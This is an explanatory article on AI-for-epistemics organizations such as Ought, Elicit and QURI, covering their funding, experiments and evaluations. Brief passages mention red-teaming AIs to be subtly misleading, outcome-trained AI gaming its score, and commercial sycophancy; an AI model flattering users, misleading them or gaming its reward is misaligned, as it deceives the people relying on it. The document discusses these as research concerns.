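# Organizations and programs building AI for epistemics: Ought, Elicit, QURI and others

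## What "AI for epistemics" means and how funders justified it

In this field, "epistemics" refers to how people and institutions form, check and revise their beliefs. "AI for epistemics" means using artificial intelligence to improve that process, so that individuals or whole societies get better at finding out what is true. Most of the tools are built on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to read, write and answer questions.

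A fact tracer is an everyday example. Suppose someone reads in a magazine that adults should drink eight glasses of water a day. The tool searches for the source of that claim, then for the source behind that one, until it reaches the earliest one it can find. The reader gets a short report on where the advice came from. A fact checker follows the same trail and also judges whether the evidence supports the claim.

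A handful of small organizations built such tools or helped others build them. Ought was a nonprofit that studied how to split hard reasoning into small steps. Elicit grew out of Ought and offers an AI research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), which Ozzie Gooen started in 2019, made software for making estimates that include their uncertainty. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, ran a hackathon for epistemic tools jointly with Elicit. The Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which helps start new organizations, funded a fellowship and a competition in the field. Donors paid for much of this work, and their stated reasons changed between 2018 and 2026.

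### Finnveden's argument

In August 2024, the researcher Lukas Finnveden made the fullest case for the field in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). He had published a list of possible projects that January, Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024), and one of his favorites was an organization that would use AI to investigate important questions.

Finnveden's argument starts from the possibility that AI will automate almost every economically relevant task that people do. If so, it will also do most of the work of finding facts, making forecasts and passing information around. Finnveden expects AI to do more than replace human analysts one for one. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so handing a question to an AI could become far cheaper than hiring a person to study it. Researchers can also control what an AI has read, which would let them run repeatable experiments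 on which ways of reasoning work best.

Finnveden also thinks that most of the risk of AI takeover or human extinction comes from "unforced errors". Hardly anyone with power wants either outcome, but many powerful people may misjudge how likely it is. He says that if he knew people would hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger of a takeover, he would more than halve his own probability of one. This personal judgment is generous because it assumes that people who see a danger clearly will also act together against it, whereas rivals in an arms race often understand the danger and still compete.

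AI companies will improve their models anyway, so these arguments alone don't give donors a reason to act. Finnveden's case for funding also depends on path dependence, meaning that early choices shape what is possible later. He describes this part as less solid than the rest, and his reasons for it vary in strength.

One is that bad judgment perpetuates itself. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear, but someone who reasons badly cannot easily tell which methods are reliable. That is plausible, and it makes public track records worth building early, because they let people judge a method by its results when they cannot assess it directly.

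Finnveden also expects people to support a new method more readily before they know what it will conclude, because each side in a dispute thinks an honest method will prove it right. Once the method has contradicted one side, that side has a motive to attack it. This is probably his best argument for moving quickly, since each unwelcome answer from an AI makes broad support harder to win, but it is still a conjecture about politics.

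The argument for investing early is weaker. Finnveden can imagine AI companies working steadily on forecasting and strategic analysis, or using their systems almost entirely for technical research, though he admits this may only reflect his own ignorance. Even if both are possible, a modest grant to an outside group might not push a company toward either. Finnveden also says that if AI companies, governments and opposition parties get powerful tools at about the same time, they can check one another.

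He also observes that political and self-serving incentives already keep public reasoning well below what current technology allows. This shows that good epistemics will not arrive by default, but if incentives led people to ignore good tools, they may well ignore better ones too.

Finnveden worries most that the work will not last. He cites the "bitter lesson", an observation from the history of AI that methods that exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on knowledge researchers built in. A carefully engineered forecasting assistant may be obsolete as soon as a stronger general model appears. Companies with far more money may also build the same thing better. He therefore advises avoiding projects that industry already has strong reasons to pursue and favoring ones that improve as computing power grows.

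In Finnveden's forecasting example, one AI could write questions about tomorrow's news, a second could forecast the answers, and a third could grade the forecasts using the next day's paper. This would produce a lot of training data. Questions about events one to twelve months away would produce less, but enough to learn which kinds of argument tend to lead to correct forecasts. Beyond a year, there would be almost no results to train on, so human judges would have to give feedback, guided by what they had learned from the medium-range experiments. He also wants red teams to make AIs as subtly misleading as possible in those experiments, to find out whether people taking the AIs' advice notice.

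A related idea is "past-casting", which means testing a model on events that have already happened but that it has not read about. This is hard because publishers update old articles, and the updates can reveal the answer. One research team dealt with this by limiting its system to a few websites with trustworthy dates, which excluded most of the web.

Some useful products fall short of these standards. One example Finnveden gives of an insufficiently ambitious goal is automating highly structured literature reviews, such as those that find and combine randomized medical trials. He argues that a tool could do this perfectly without speeding up strategic thinking very much. Elicit later moved toward this kind of work.

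### Open Philanthropy's grants to Ought

The first large donor was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose largest funding partner is the foundation Good Ventures. It had a narrower reason for supporting Ought, whose research it saw as relevant to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. Open Philanthropy's *Ought* (2020) lists grants of $525,000 in 2018, $1,000,000 over two years in 2019, and $1,593,333 in 2020.

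The last figure is uncertain because Good Ventures' *Ought* (2020) puts the 2020 grant at $1,333,333, which is $260,000 less. Both funders describe the grant as general support, so the two sums are not for different projects. A second donor could account for the difference, but neither funder names one.

In 2018 Ought was a new organization founded by Andreas Stuhlmüller, a former Stanford researcher. Its stated mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think." Open Philanthropy described the planned research as work on deliberation and amplification, meaning ways to organize the thinking of people and algorithms so that the combined system stays aligned with human interests even as the algorithms do a larger share. The later grants refer to factored cognition, which splits a hard reasoning task into small steps, each done by someone who sees little of the whole.

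Stuhlmüller believed that people would eventually use AI to deliberate and make wise decisions, which is close to what the field now calls epistemics. Open Philanthropy hardly relied on that idea to justify its grant. It said that the research was important and neglected, that Ought's plan looked flexible, and that there were minor signs the organization was well run. It also said that it trusted the judgment of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who was excited about Ought. Christiano was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and was giving Ought a grant of his own, so his view was not an independent second opinion.

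Open Philanthropy's program officer expected to lean strongly toward renewing Ought's funding if its research looked impressive to the funder and its advisers. Other measures of success mattered less at that stage, and nobody at Open Philanthropy was yet asking whether a tool had improved anyone's decisions. In 2020 a committee set the size of the grant by pooling its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy said its view of the pros and cons had changed little.

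### The call for proposals

By late 2025 Open Philanthropy had renamed itself Coefficient Giving and had a case for funding epistemic tools in their own right. The aim was to improve high-stakes decisions, especially about global catastrophic risks such as those from AI and engineered pandemics. Its *Request for Proposals*, subtitled "AI for Forecasting and Sound Reasoning", offered around $8–10 million in total. A typical project would receive between $100,000 and $1 million and run for six months to two years. Finnveden gave substantial input to the text, and its writers also thanked Gooen, among others.

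One branch of the call covered judgmental forecasting, or giving probabilities for events that can't be predicted from statistics alone. Coefficient Giving, which asked for both accuracy and relevance, wanted AI systems that answer forecasting questions and systems that build explicit models, explain the reasoning behind a forecast, or break a vague question into measurable parts.

Accuracy can be measured clearly, and a common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If a forecaster believes the true probability is q but states p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q, so the best strategy is to state their real belief.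 Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper", and this is the sense of accuracy requested in the call.

Relevance has no such formula. Coefficient Giving gave the example of an election. If a candidate's chances rise from 45% to 60%, most people have no reason to do anything differently. A forecast of how far emissions would fall under a particular carbon tax is more useful, because someone can use it to decide whether to adopt the tax.

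The other branch, sound reasoning, covered research on whether AI models reason well and help their users reason well, along with tools such as fact tracers and argument analyzers. One suggested test was to ask a model why it gave an answer, change the factor it cited, and see whether the answer changed. If it didn't, that factor was probably not the real cause. One suggested tool would read a debate and propose bets that the two sides could make. Coefficient Giving said it was much less sure of its ideas about sound reasoning than about forecasting, and expected to fund more forecasting projects.

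The whole call assumes that AI companies will fix glaring errors without charitable help, because a lawyer will not keep paying for a tool that invents court cases. Subtler errors and biases may survive because they do not hurt sales. This argument is strongest for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter or agree with its user. Mild flattery often pleases customers, so companies have a commercial reason to keep it. The argument is less convincing for calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, because a bank or a hospital might well pay for a well-calibrated model.

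Forecasting projects are harder to justify by the same test. Coefficient Giving thought that leading models might match the best human forecasters before 2030 even without special training for the task. If that is right, a grant to build a more accurate forecaster provides a head start of a few years at most. The case is stronger for funding work that connects forecasts to decisions, because general progress in AI will not necessarily produce it.

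Coefficient Giving also responded to the AI safety objection that funding these tools might speed up AI in general, by producing useful training data or giving developers new benchmarks to aim for. It replied that the sums were modest, that the projects focused more on applications than on the underlying models, and that better calibration and transparency would reduce catastrophic risk. It had also tried to set the scope so that it wouldn't reward agentic or deceptive abilities.

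A few million dollars is indeed tiny beside what AI companies spend. But the funder also hoped that its evaluations would start a "race to the top among AI developers", and a benchmark influential enough to do that would also affect capabilities. So the reply depends on whether the abilities being measured are safe to improve. Finnveden did not recommend research on training models mostly on AI-written text, which would help with past-casting over very long periods, because he expected such training to be very useful for AI capabilities in general.

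### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving stopped accepting proposals in early February 2026. On February 25 it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but it expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, although Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It has not listed the winning proposals on the call's page, so it is unclear how much of the $8–10 million was granted.

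The funder gave no reason in either notice. Lack of money is unlikely to be the reason. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, reported more than $1 billion in giving for 2025 and plans to grow further. Later in 2026, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) put its AI safety commitments on track to exceed $1 billion that year, up from $351 million the year before. Those commitments included $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, which is nearly seven times the upper figure for the whole call. So the funder was still paying for better information about AI. It named staff time as the main limit on its work and may have considered a small specialist fund a poor use of that time, but this is a guess.

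The effects reached Nuño Sempere, a former QURI researcher, who wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that a grant related to his forecasting newsletter would not be renewed. He also conceded to skeptics that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, have struggled to connect with real decisions and risk turning into casinos.

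### Was forecasting worth the money?

Doubts about forecasting were older than the closure. When Open Philanthropy launched its forecasting program, a commenter on *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program* described climbing the leaderboards as addictive and disliked the idea that superforecasters' numbers deserve extra credit for being "backed by science". (Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.)

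The dispute peaked after the fund closed, with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. Its author, who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold, was writing for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to give where money does the most good. It estimated that the movement had spent close to $100 million on forecasting. It argued that forecasting had produced platforms, tournaments and a programming language, QURI's Squiggle, but no clear case of a better decision on something that mattered, while other causes could point to hens freed from cages or about 200,000 lives saved from malaria. The author compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose fans went looking for problems to solve with it, and suspected that funding continued because forecasting is fun and had become part of the movement's culture.

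Some of the post's accounting was wrong. A member of the Swift Centre, which makes forecasts for organizations, replied that the center had never received the millions the post attributed to it and had earned most of its income from clients, and the author accepted the correction. Another commenter estimated that forecasting received perhaps $10 million a year of the giving to AI and the long-term future, and reached that figure only by counting groups such as METR, which evaluates AI models.

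The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the longest defense, and reposted it as *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*. The reply said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and had advised senior US national security officials, but could not publish many of the details. One public example was Coefficient Giving's decision to fund better AI benchmarks, which drew partly on forecasts from the institute's tournament on existential risk. The chief executive also admitted that the impact had fallen far short of what was hoped for. Outsiders cannot check the private cases, and the institute could have influenced decisions without improving them. One reader suspected that its advice had made company policies worse, because superforecasters tend to rate the risk of extinction from AI as very low, which the reader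 considered a serious mistake.

The economist Eva Vivalt had firmer numbers from her research on forecasts of social science experiments. Averaging several people's forecasts cut the mean squared error by about 60%, and further adjustments removed about 60% of what was left, leaving roughly 16% of the original error. She uses such forecasts to decide how large an experiment needs to be, but she was still planning the randomized trial that would test how they affect decision-making inside large institutions.

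A grantmaker at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, agreed that the enthusiasm had exceeded the evidence but thought it was too early to call the work a failure. The grantmaker argued that no important institution acts differently on a 63% forecast than on a 65% one. The grantmaker saw the value in the process of forecasting, which requires an organization to ask precise questions, bring disagreements into the open and explain its reasoning.

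That view poses a problem for AI forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expected AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and Finnveden thought AI forecasts would spread more easily than human ones because people already score AI systems numerically. But if an institution benefits mainly from doing the work, an AI that supplies the finished forecast removes much of the benefit. Tools that help staff frame questions and argue about them would preserve more of it.

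Organizations like QURI had trouble raising money even while funders were interested. Gooen has recalled that fundraising was hard even though QURI mostly asked for much less than $1 million, a year at a time. Most effective altruist donors had settled on technical AI safety or biosecurity. Two large funders took an interest in work like his, first the FTX Future Fund and later Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, but both closed fairly quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund, another QURI backer, is also closing, and *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a successor with about $1 million in seed money. Gooen, whose institute stopped taking on new work in 2026, thought new wealth from the AI company Anthropic might change this but had not seen it happen yet. He warned someone who wanted to start an incubator that it is easy to create new organizations that no one will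 fund.

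## Ought and Elicit: breaking reasoning into steps that can be checked

Open Philanthropy's later grants to Ought supported research on factored cognition. If that approach works, people could supervise an AI by checking its reasoning a piece at a time, even when the whole is too long or too difficult for any one of them. Ought first tested the idea on people, without any AI.

### Judging film reviews one step at a time

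In an experiment that Ought reported in January 2020, an expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film was progressive about gender. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. In either case, the expert then argued for the claim using subclaims and short quotes from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes meant to undermine the argument.

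The judges evaluated steps of an argument without seeing the review. One judge might see the main claim and its subclaims, and estimate how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Another might see a single subclaim and the quotes for and against it. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

Ought tested three lengths of argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotes, and at depth 2, the argument added subclaims and averaged about four steps. Ought used depth 0 to check whether people could guess the answers from general knowledge, and they couldn't. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right.

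Ought most wanted to avoid accepting false claims, so it looked for the scoring rule with the highest recall (the share of true claims that the judges accepted) while keeping precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) above 80%.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
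| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

The arguments helped, but these figures overstate how well the method works because Ought chose the scoring rules after seeing the data. In the top row, for example, judges with no evidence reached 100% precision because only two claims passed the threshold and both happened to be true. At depth 2, the best rule took nearly the lowest estimate that any judge gave for a step and required it to exceed 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, which took the 25th percentile of the estimates and required 50%, precision fell to 60%, compared with about 50% for accepting every claim.

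Ought acknowledged this sensitivity and said judges disagreed widely about the same step. It also said the results did not show whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. That is a serious gap, because factored cognition is supposed to let people handle longer arguments by splitting them further.

The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The evidence for that was scattered across the review, and no short quote could convey it. Judges also often didn't notice that an argument lacked key evidence. Ought suggested letting the second expert explain objections in words and using larger trees with simpler steps, but it had not tried either.

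### Can hard problems be split at all?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth criticized the general idea in 2022. The workers in these schemes are people, or AIs trained to imitate people, so he expected the schemes to have the same problems as human organizations. He accepted that some problems can be split up well, such as those solved by production lines and competitive markets. But he argued that a plan to make AI safe this way needs almost every part of the problem to be splittable, and that one part that isn't could make the plan fail.

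Wentworth also described how bad answers could spread without anyone meaning harm. A worker deep in a large hierarchy ignores the assigned question and sends up an urgent message for the person at the top. Each level passes the message on if it is persuasive, whether or not it is true, so a big enough hierarchy would end up selecting for persuasiveness.

Wei Dai, who was also skeptical of such schemes, replied that economists mostly blame organizations' inefficiency on conflicting interests, which should largely disappear if all the workers are copies of one person. Wentworth answered that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who mostly wanted the same thing. Another commenter pointed out that groups achieve things individuals cannot, often by dividing up the work.

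The film reviews partly support Wentworth's objection, because the context needed to settle a question sometimes could not fit into any one step. But his objection is strongest against using factored cognition to solve alignment as a whole. A useful product only needs a task that splits well, and researchers had already worked out how to split one such task, reviewing scientific literature.

### From experiments to a product

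By then Ought had moved on from experiments like the one with film reviews. In a question-and-answer session in August 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task for an experiment had felt about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the staff couldn't tell whether factoring was at fault or they should have picked a simpler task. Building something for real users would show them which tasks mattered.

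Ought built its product, Elicit, on the principle of process supervision, which means checking or training an AI on the steps of its reasoning and not only on its final answer. The main case for this approach is Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which gives the example of a person deciding whether to take iron supplements. The person first clarifies the question and searches for papers. For each study, they ask whether it covers people like them, whether it is a randomized trial or an analysis of such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low. They discard any study that fails and summarize the rest. They trust the answer because each step makes sense, without waiting to see how iron affects them.

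Elicit split such questions further. To find out whether a study was double-blind (neither participants nor researchers knew who was getting the real treatment), the system could first check whether there was a placebo. To do that, it could look for paragraphs about placebos and check whether each one mentions a placebo group. A small model can handle that last step, and a person can check its answer by reading one paragraph.

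Ought preferred this design for two reasons. The outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive too late to learn from. Also, an AI trained only to score well on results may eventually find ways to get a high score without doing what people want, which becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more capable.

Ought conceded that training a whole system on its final results nearly always gives a better score on any single measure, and that research on vision and language had already gone that way. It argued that somebody should still have an alternative ready, because people may want one if early advanced AI causes trouble. That argument is reasonable, but it only works if the alternative is good enough that people would switch to it.

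Elicit became a separate company in 2023 and announced $9 million in new funding that September. In February 2025 it announced another $22 million, this time to expand beyond academia.

### A systematic review in Elicit

In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a question, choose which to include by fixed criteria and summarize them. In May 2026 Elicit updated its tool for these reviews to support PRISMA 2020, a standard for reporting how a review was done. Elicit demonstrated the tool with a review of whether GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, help adults with alcohol use disorder.

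Elicit starts with a search. It can run keyword searches of PubMed, a database of medical papers, and of a register of clinical trials. It can also run a semantic search across 138 million papers, which finds those with a similar meaning even if they use different words. The tool records every search. Anyone can repeat a keyword search and get the same results, but Elicit admits that semantic search is less transparent and harder to reproduce.

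Next, Elicit screens the papers, first by title and abstract and then by full text. It can also act as a second reviewer alongside a person. The user can edit the criteria before screening, and afterwards can read the reason and supporting quotes for each decision and overrule it. Checking the criteria is probably the best use of the user's time, because one bad criterion affects every paper. In its 2025 tests, Elicit traced about half of its wrongful exclusions to criteria that the software had written badly.

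For the papers that remain, Elicit fills in a table with details such as the number of participants and the treatment they received. Clicking any entry shows the passage, table or figure it came from. Finally, Elicit writes a report on up to 200 papers, with citations and a diagram showing how many papers it dropped at each stage. A reader can trace a sentence in the report to a paper, and from there to the evidence.

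This is much easier to check than a chatbot's finished answer. It has the same weakness as the film experiment, because a quote shows what supports an answer but not what is missing. A user who clicks on a passage about the size of a trial won't learn that another page reports how many people dropped out. The user also has no passages to click on from papers the search missed.

Lagisz, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Using Elicit AI research assistant for data extraction in systematic reviews*, ran the same extractions from different accounts. They got the same values 90% of the time, but the same supporting quotes only 46% of the time and the same reasoning only 30%. Some of this variation is harmless, since a paper may give its sample size in several places. But it suggests that the explanation Elicit shows is not always a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and process supervision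 depends on having such a record.

### The test against Cochrane reviews

The largest evaluation used reviews from Cochrane, an organization known for careful reviews of medical evidence. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues treated Cochrane's published decisions as the right answers and tested each stage of Elicit's workflow separately. They presented the results at a health economics conference in Vienna in November 2026. Four of the eight authors worked for the drug company Pfizer and four for Elicit, including Ben Rachbach, who had worked on the film-review experiment.

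For the search stage, they entered the titles of 888 reviews and counted how many of each review's studies Elicit found. Average recall was 95.0%. Each review had equal weight, and the average review had only eight or nine studies in the test, so poor results on a few large reviews would barely lower the average.

In abstract screening, Elicit kept 96.9% of the relevant papers (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly rejected 92.5% of the irrelevant ones (its specificity). It missed about 29 of the 931 relevant abstracts and kept 902. It also let in about 387 of the 5,162 irrelevant ones, so its precision, the share of kept abstracts that were relevant, was 902 out of 1,289, or 70%.

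That 70% depends heavily on the mix of papers. About 15% of the abstracts in the test were relevant, and a broad search usually brings in far more junk. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 abstracts are relevant. At the same rates, Elicit would keep about 97 of them along with about 743 irrelevant ones, and precision would fall to about 12%. In general, if a share r of the papers is relevant,

precision = (sensitivity × r) / (sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)).

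Even at 12%, the tool would be useful, because a person would read about 840 abstracts instead of 10,000 and miss three relevant papers. But someone who saw only the 70% figure would badly underestimate the work left to do.

Full-text screening kept 99.5% of the relevant papers and rejected 70.1% of the others. If errors at each stage were independent, the search and both rounds of screening together would keep about 92% of the relevant studies (0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995). This is a rough estimate because Tang and colleagues used different sets of papers at each stage. Elicit was right on 95.6% of 319 extraction tasks.

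### Why other evaluations were less favorable

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews*, a 2025 study by independent researchers, reported that Elicit found on average 37.9% of the studies in four published reviews, while the original searches had found 93.5%. Elicit's precision was higher, at 39.6% compared with 7.55%, and it found some relevant studies that the original searches had missed. The researchers recommended using Elicit for preliminary searches and to supplement traditional searching, but not to replace it.

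Keyword search, which Elicit added in October 2025, cannot explain the jump from 38% to 95%, because Tang and colleagues also used semantic search alone. The search engine may have improved. The number of results probably matters too, since a short list tends to have high precision and low recall, as in the 2025 comparison. *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs* (Prasad, 2026) reported that Elicit's recall on a standard set of biomedical questions was 60.3% when it could return only 50 papers, compared with 40.3% for the next-best system. Elicit may therefore be a very good search engine and still fall well short of 95% on a harder task. Prasad works at Elicit and also took part in the Cochrane evaluation.

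Extraction results depend even more on how people score them. *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit with a human reviewer on seven items from each of 20 randomized trials. Elicit gave more information than the human in 29.3% of cases, the same information in 20.7%, only part of it in 45.7%, and an answer that deviated from the human's in 4.3%. Elicit was right 95.7% of the time if only deviations count as errors, almost exactly the figure in the Cochrane evaluation, but 50% of the time if its answer must be at least as complete as the human's.

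The scores also depend on which items were tested. Elicit was weakest on the effects of the treatment, where Bianchi and colleagues rated 95% of its answers as only partly equal to the human's. Tang and colleagues tested extraction of methods, participants and treatments, but not results. Reviews are mainly meant to report results, so the 95.6% figure excludes what may be the hardest and most important part of the job.

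Bianchi's team was also testing an old product. Their paper, *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model*, submitted in February 2025, described Elicit as using GPT-3, a model from 2020. Later studies were somewhat more favorable. In *Evaluating the AI Tool “Elicit” as a Semi-Automated Second Reviewer*, Hilkenmeier, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) measured 81.4% accuracy for Elicit and 86.7% for people, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues found precision and recall of around 90% for both Elicit and ChatGPT, and invented content in 4% of the data from the two tools combined. Both teams tested AI as a second reviewer, and Helms Andersen and colleagues wanted a person to reconcile its answers with those of a human extractor.

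Elicit cites a better figure from the preprint of a randomized trial, in which its hallucination rate was 1.0% over 5,100 data points, matching experienced human reviewers. The trial tested for noninferiority, which means the new method is no worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This is Elicit's own summary of the trial. A hallucination rate covers only invented or false content, so it doesn't count relevant facts that an answer leaves out.

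The Cochrane figures could be accurate despite company involvement. Pfizer has its own reasons to want an accurate tool, and some outside users have reported even better results. VDI/VDE, a German consulting firm that used Elicit for a review of educational programs, counted 1,502 correct extractions and 9 errors. But a company chooses which tests to run and publicize, and its methods can change between them. In 2025 Elicit reported a specificity of 62.8% for screening. A year later it reported 92.5%, using new screening models and a different set of irrelevant papers, so these figures don't show how much the software improved. An independent team could settle much of this by running the current version on whole reviews, including the results of each study.

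### Pharmaceutical customers and the Research Agent

In 2026 Elicit turned toward the drug industry. That April it reported more than 500 conversations with leading pharmaceutical companies and outside advisers. In August it launched a Research Agent for "high-stakes decisions", expanding a version introduced in December 2025. According to Elicit, the Agent gathers evidence from journals, public data and a customer's own documents, and produces reports, slides, calculations and analyses of biological data. *AI-powered research is now multiplayer* (Mohanty and Annamalai, 2026) describes this as an expansion from automating evidence reviews to doing more with the evidence.

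The Agent can also work on a schedule. In *Introducing Routines*, Annamalai (2026) gave the example of a user who asks it to look every Monday for new evidence on CAR-T therapies, which use a patient's modified immune cells, and add anything important to a summary. The Agent decides what is important, and the user reviews the updated summary and the sources.

In October 2023, Elicit said it would make AI safer by helping people reason better about important decisions, including AI policy and coordination, and by showing that process supervision works in a real product. It said users would then learn to demand transparency, other companies would learn how to provide it, and the developers of the underlying models would support them.

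The systematic review tool is decent evidence for the second aim, because customers pay for software that shows its sources and lets them correct each stage. But drug companies already needed traceable evidence, so their interest is weak evidence that ordinary users will demand the same from a chatbot. The influence on AI developers is harder to see. In January 2025 Elicit was still arguing that reinforcement learning, which usually rewards a model for good results, could not deliver safe intelligence in the long term.

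The Research Agent fits the 2023 plan less well. Its reports cite their sources sentence by sentence, but the citations don't show why the Agent ignored other evidence. The more work it does between check-ins, the more its users are judging a finished product, which is closer to the outcome supervision that Ought warned about. Elicit could limit this by letting users inspect the Agent's choices, as they can with screening decisions in a review.

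Faster and more careful reviews of medical evidence are valuable for decision-making, but they have little to do with AI policy. They also resemble Finnveden's example of a goal that is not ambitious enough, and drug companies can pay for them without help from donors. Elicit might still use that income to build tools for governments or AI safety researchers. In 2022, when Elicit was still part of a nonprofit, its developers said that balancing research against what users wanted was already difficult, and they expected it to be harder in a for-profit company.

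## QURI: probability models and automated review of writing

Many decisions depend on numbers that no study has measured, such as how much good a proposed charity would do, so someone has to estimate them. Ozzie Gooen started from the idea that researchers should write these estimates as probability distributions, which show how likely each possible value is, and carry the uncertainty through to the final answer. Few people did this, partly because the software was expensive or hard to learn.

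### Guesstimate

Gooen quit his job to build Guesstimate, a free spreadsheet that runs in a web browser. An ordinary spreadsheet might give the number of pianos in Boston as 100,000. In the example from Guesstimate's *Introduction*, the user enters a range of 85,000 to 150,000 instead. The software picks a random value for each uncertain cell, does the calculation, and repeats this thousands of times. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of results.

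Users can choose the shape of each distribution. Guesstimate's *Input Types* recommends a lognormal distribution for quantities that must be positive and could be very large. The user enters a 90% range, which leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below it and a 5% chance that it is above it.

Suppose a writing tool saves 0.5 to 2 hours per post, and writers use it on 100 to 1,000 posts. Both are 90% ranges from independent lognormal distributions. Multiplying the two low ends and then the two high ends gives a total of 50 to 2,000 hours. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates* (2016) described this shortcut as "quite incorrect". The actual 90% range for the total is about 82 to 1,212 hours.

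It is narrower because the extremes rarely coincide. There is a 5% chance that the tool saves less than half an hour per post and a 5% chance that writers use it on fewer than 100 posts, but only a 0.25% chance of both.

The exact calculation uses logarithms. The median saving is 1 hour per post, and the ends of that range are a factor of 2 away. The median number of posts is about 316, and the ends are a factor of 3.16 away. For independent lognormal quantities, the combined factor is

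exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3.16)²)) ≈ 3.83,

and 316 divided and multiplied by 3.83 gives the range above. The shortcut uses a factor of 2 × 3.16 = 6.32, which produces roughly a 98% range. The average total is about 440 hours, well above the median of 316, because a few very large outcomes pull it up. That matters to donors who compare projects by their average effect.

But the answer assumes that the two quantities are independent, and a tool that saves more time will probably attract more users. If the two rose and fell together perfectly, 50 to 2,000 would be correct. The software accounts for such a connection only if the author builds it into the model.

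### Squiggle

Large models were hard to manage in Guesstimate, so in 2022 QURI released Squiggle, a programming language for estimates. The illustration takes three lines:

```
hoursPerPost = 0.5 to 2
posts = 100 to 1000
hoursPerPost * posts
```

Authors can also write functions. *Squiggle Early Access* gives an example that estimates the number of piano tuners in New York for any future year, using a range for how fast the city will grow. Because a model is plain text, two people can compare their beliefs line by line, as programmers compare versions of their code.

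One early user worried that Squiggle was too niche and asked why anyone needed it when Guesstimate handled simple models and established languages such as Stan handled complicated ones. Gooen replied that those languages mainly serve people analyzing large datasets. Squiggle is easier to read and starts almost instantly in a browser, but it can't do Bayesian inference, so it can't revise an estimate in light of new data. It is useful for writing down beliefs, but the user's worry turned out to be well founded.

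QURI hoped that people would build on one another's estimates. In August 2023, it launched Squiggle Hub, a website for sharing models. *Announcing Squiggle Hub* described a hypothetical researcher who estimates the value of work on AI policy and biosafety. Another researcher could import those figures into a model for choosing donations, which would update whenever the first researcher revised them. At launch, though, users could reuse each other's models only by copying and pasting the code.

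### Squiggle AI

QURI found that even experts struggled with basic programming and often made mistakes in their models. In January 2025 it released Squiggle AI, which uses a language model to write the code.

The user types a question, such as whether restoring Notre-Dame or giving to the Against Malaria Foundation does more good. The system sends it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, along with about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of information about Squiggle. Claude writes a first version of the program. If the program fails to run, the system sends it back to Claude to fix until it runs. Claude can then look for suspicious results and adjust the estimates, and then add explanations. Users choose how many times to repeat these last two steps.

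The output is usually 100 to 200 lines of code beside charts of the results. In the cathedral example, the model estimated that $1 billion would buy 8 million years of healthy life if spent on malaria prevention and 9,000 if spent on the restoration. A reader who doubts these estimates can find the assumption behind them and change it.

A full run cost $0.10 to $0.35 and usually took under three minutes. Gooen said the tool had cut the time he needed to make a model from 2–3 hours to 10–30 minutes. Thirty people outside the team had run it 168 times in recent months. Runs sometimes stalled, complex requests often failed, and the tool did not search the web for data.

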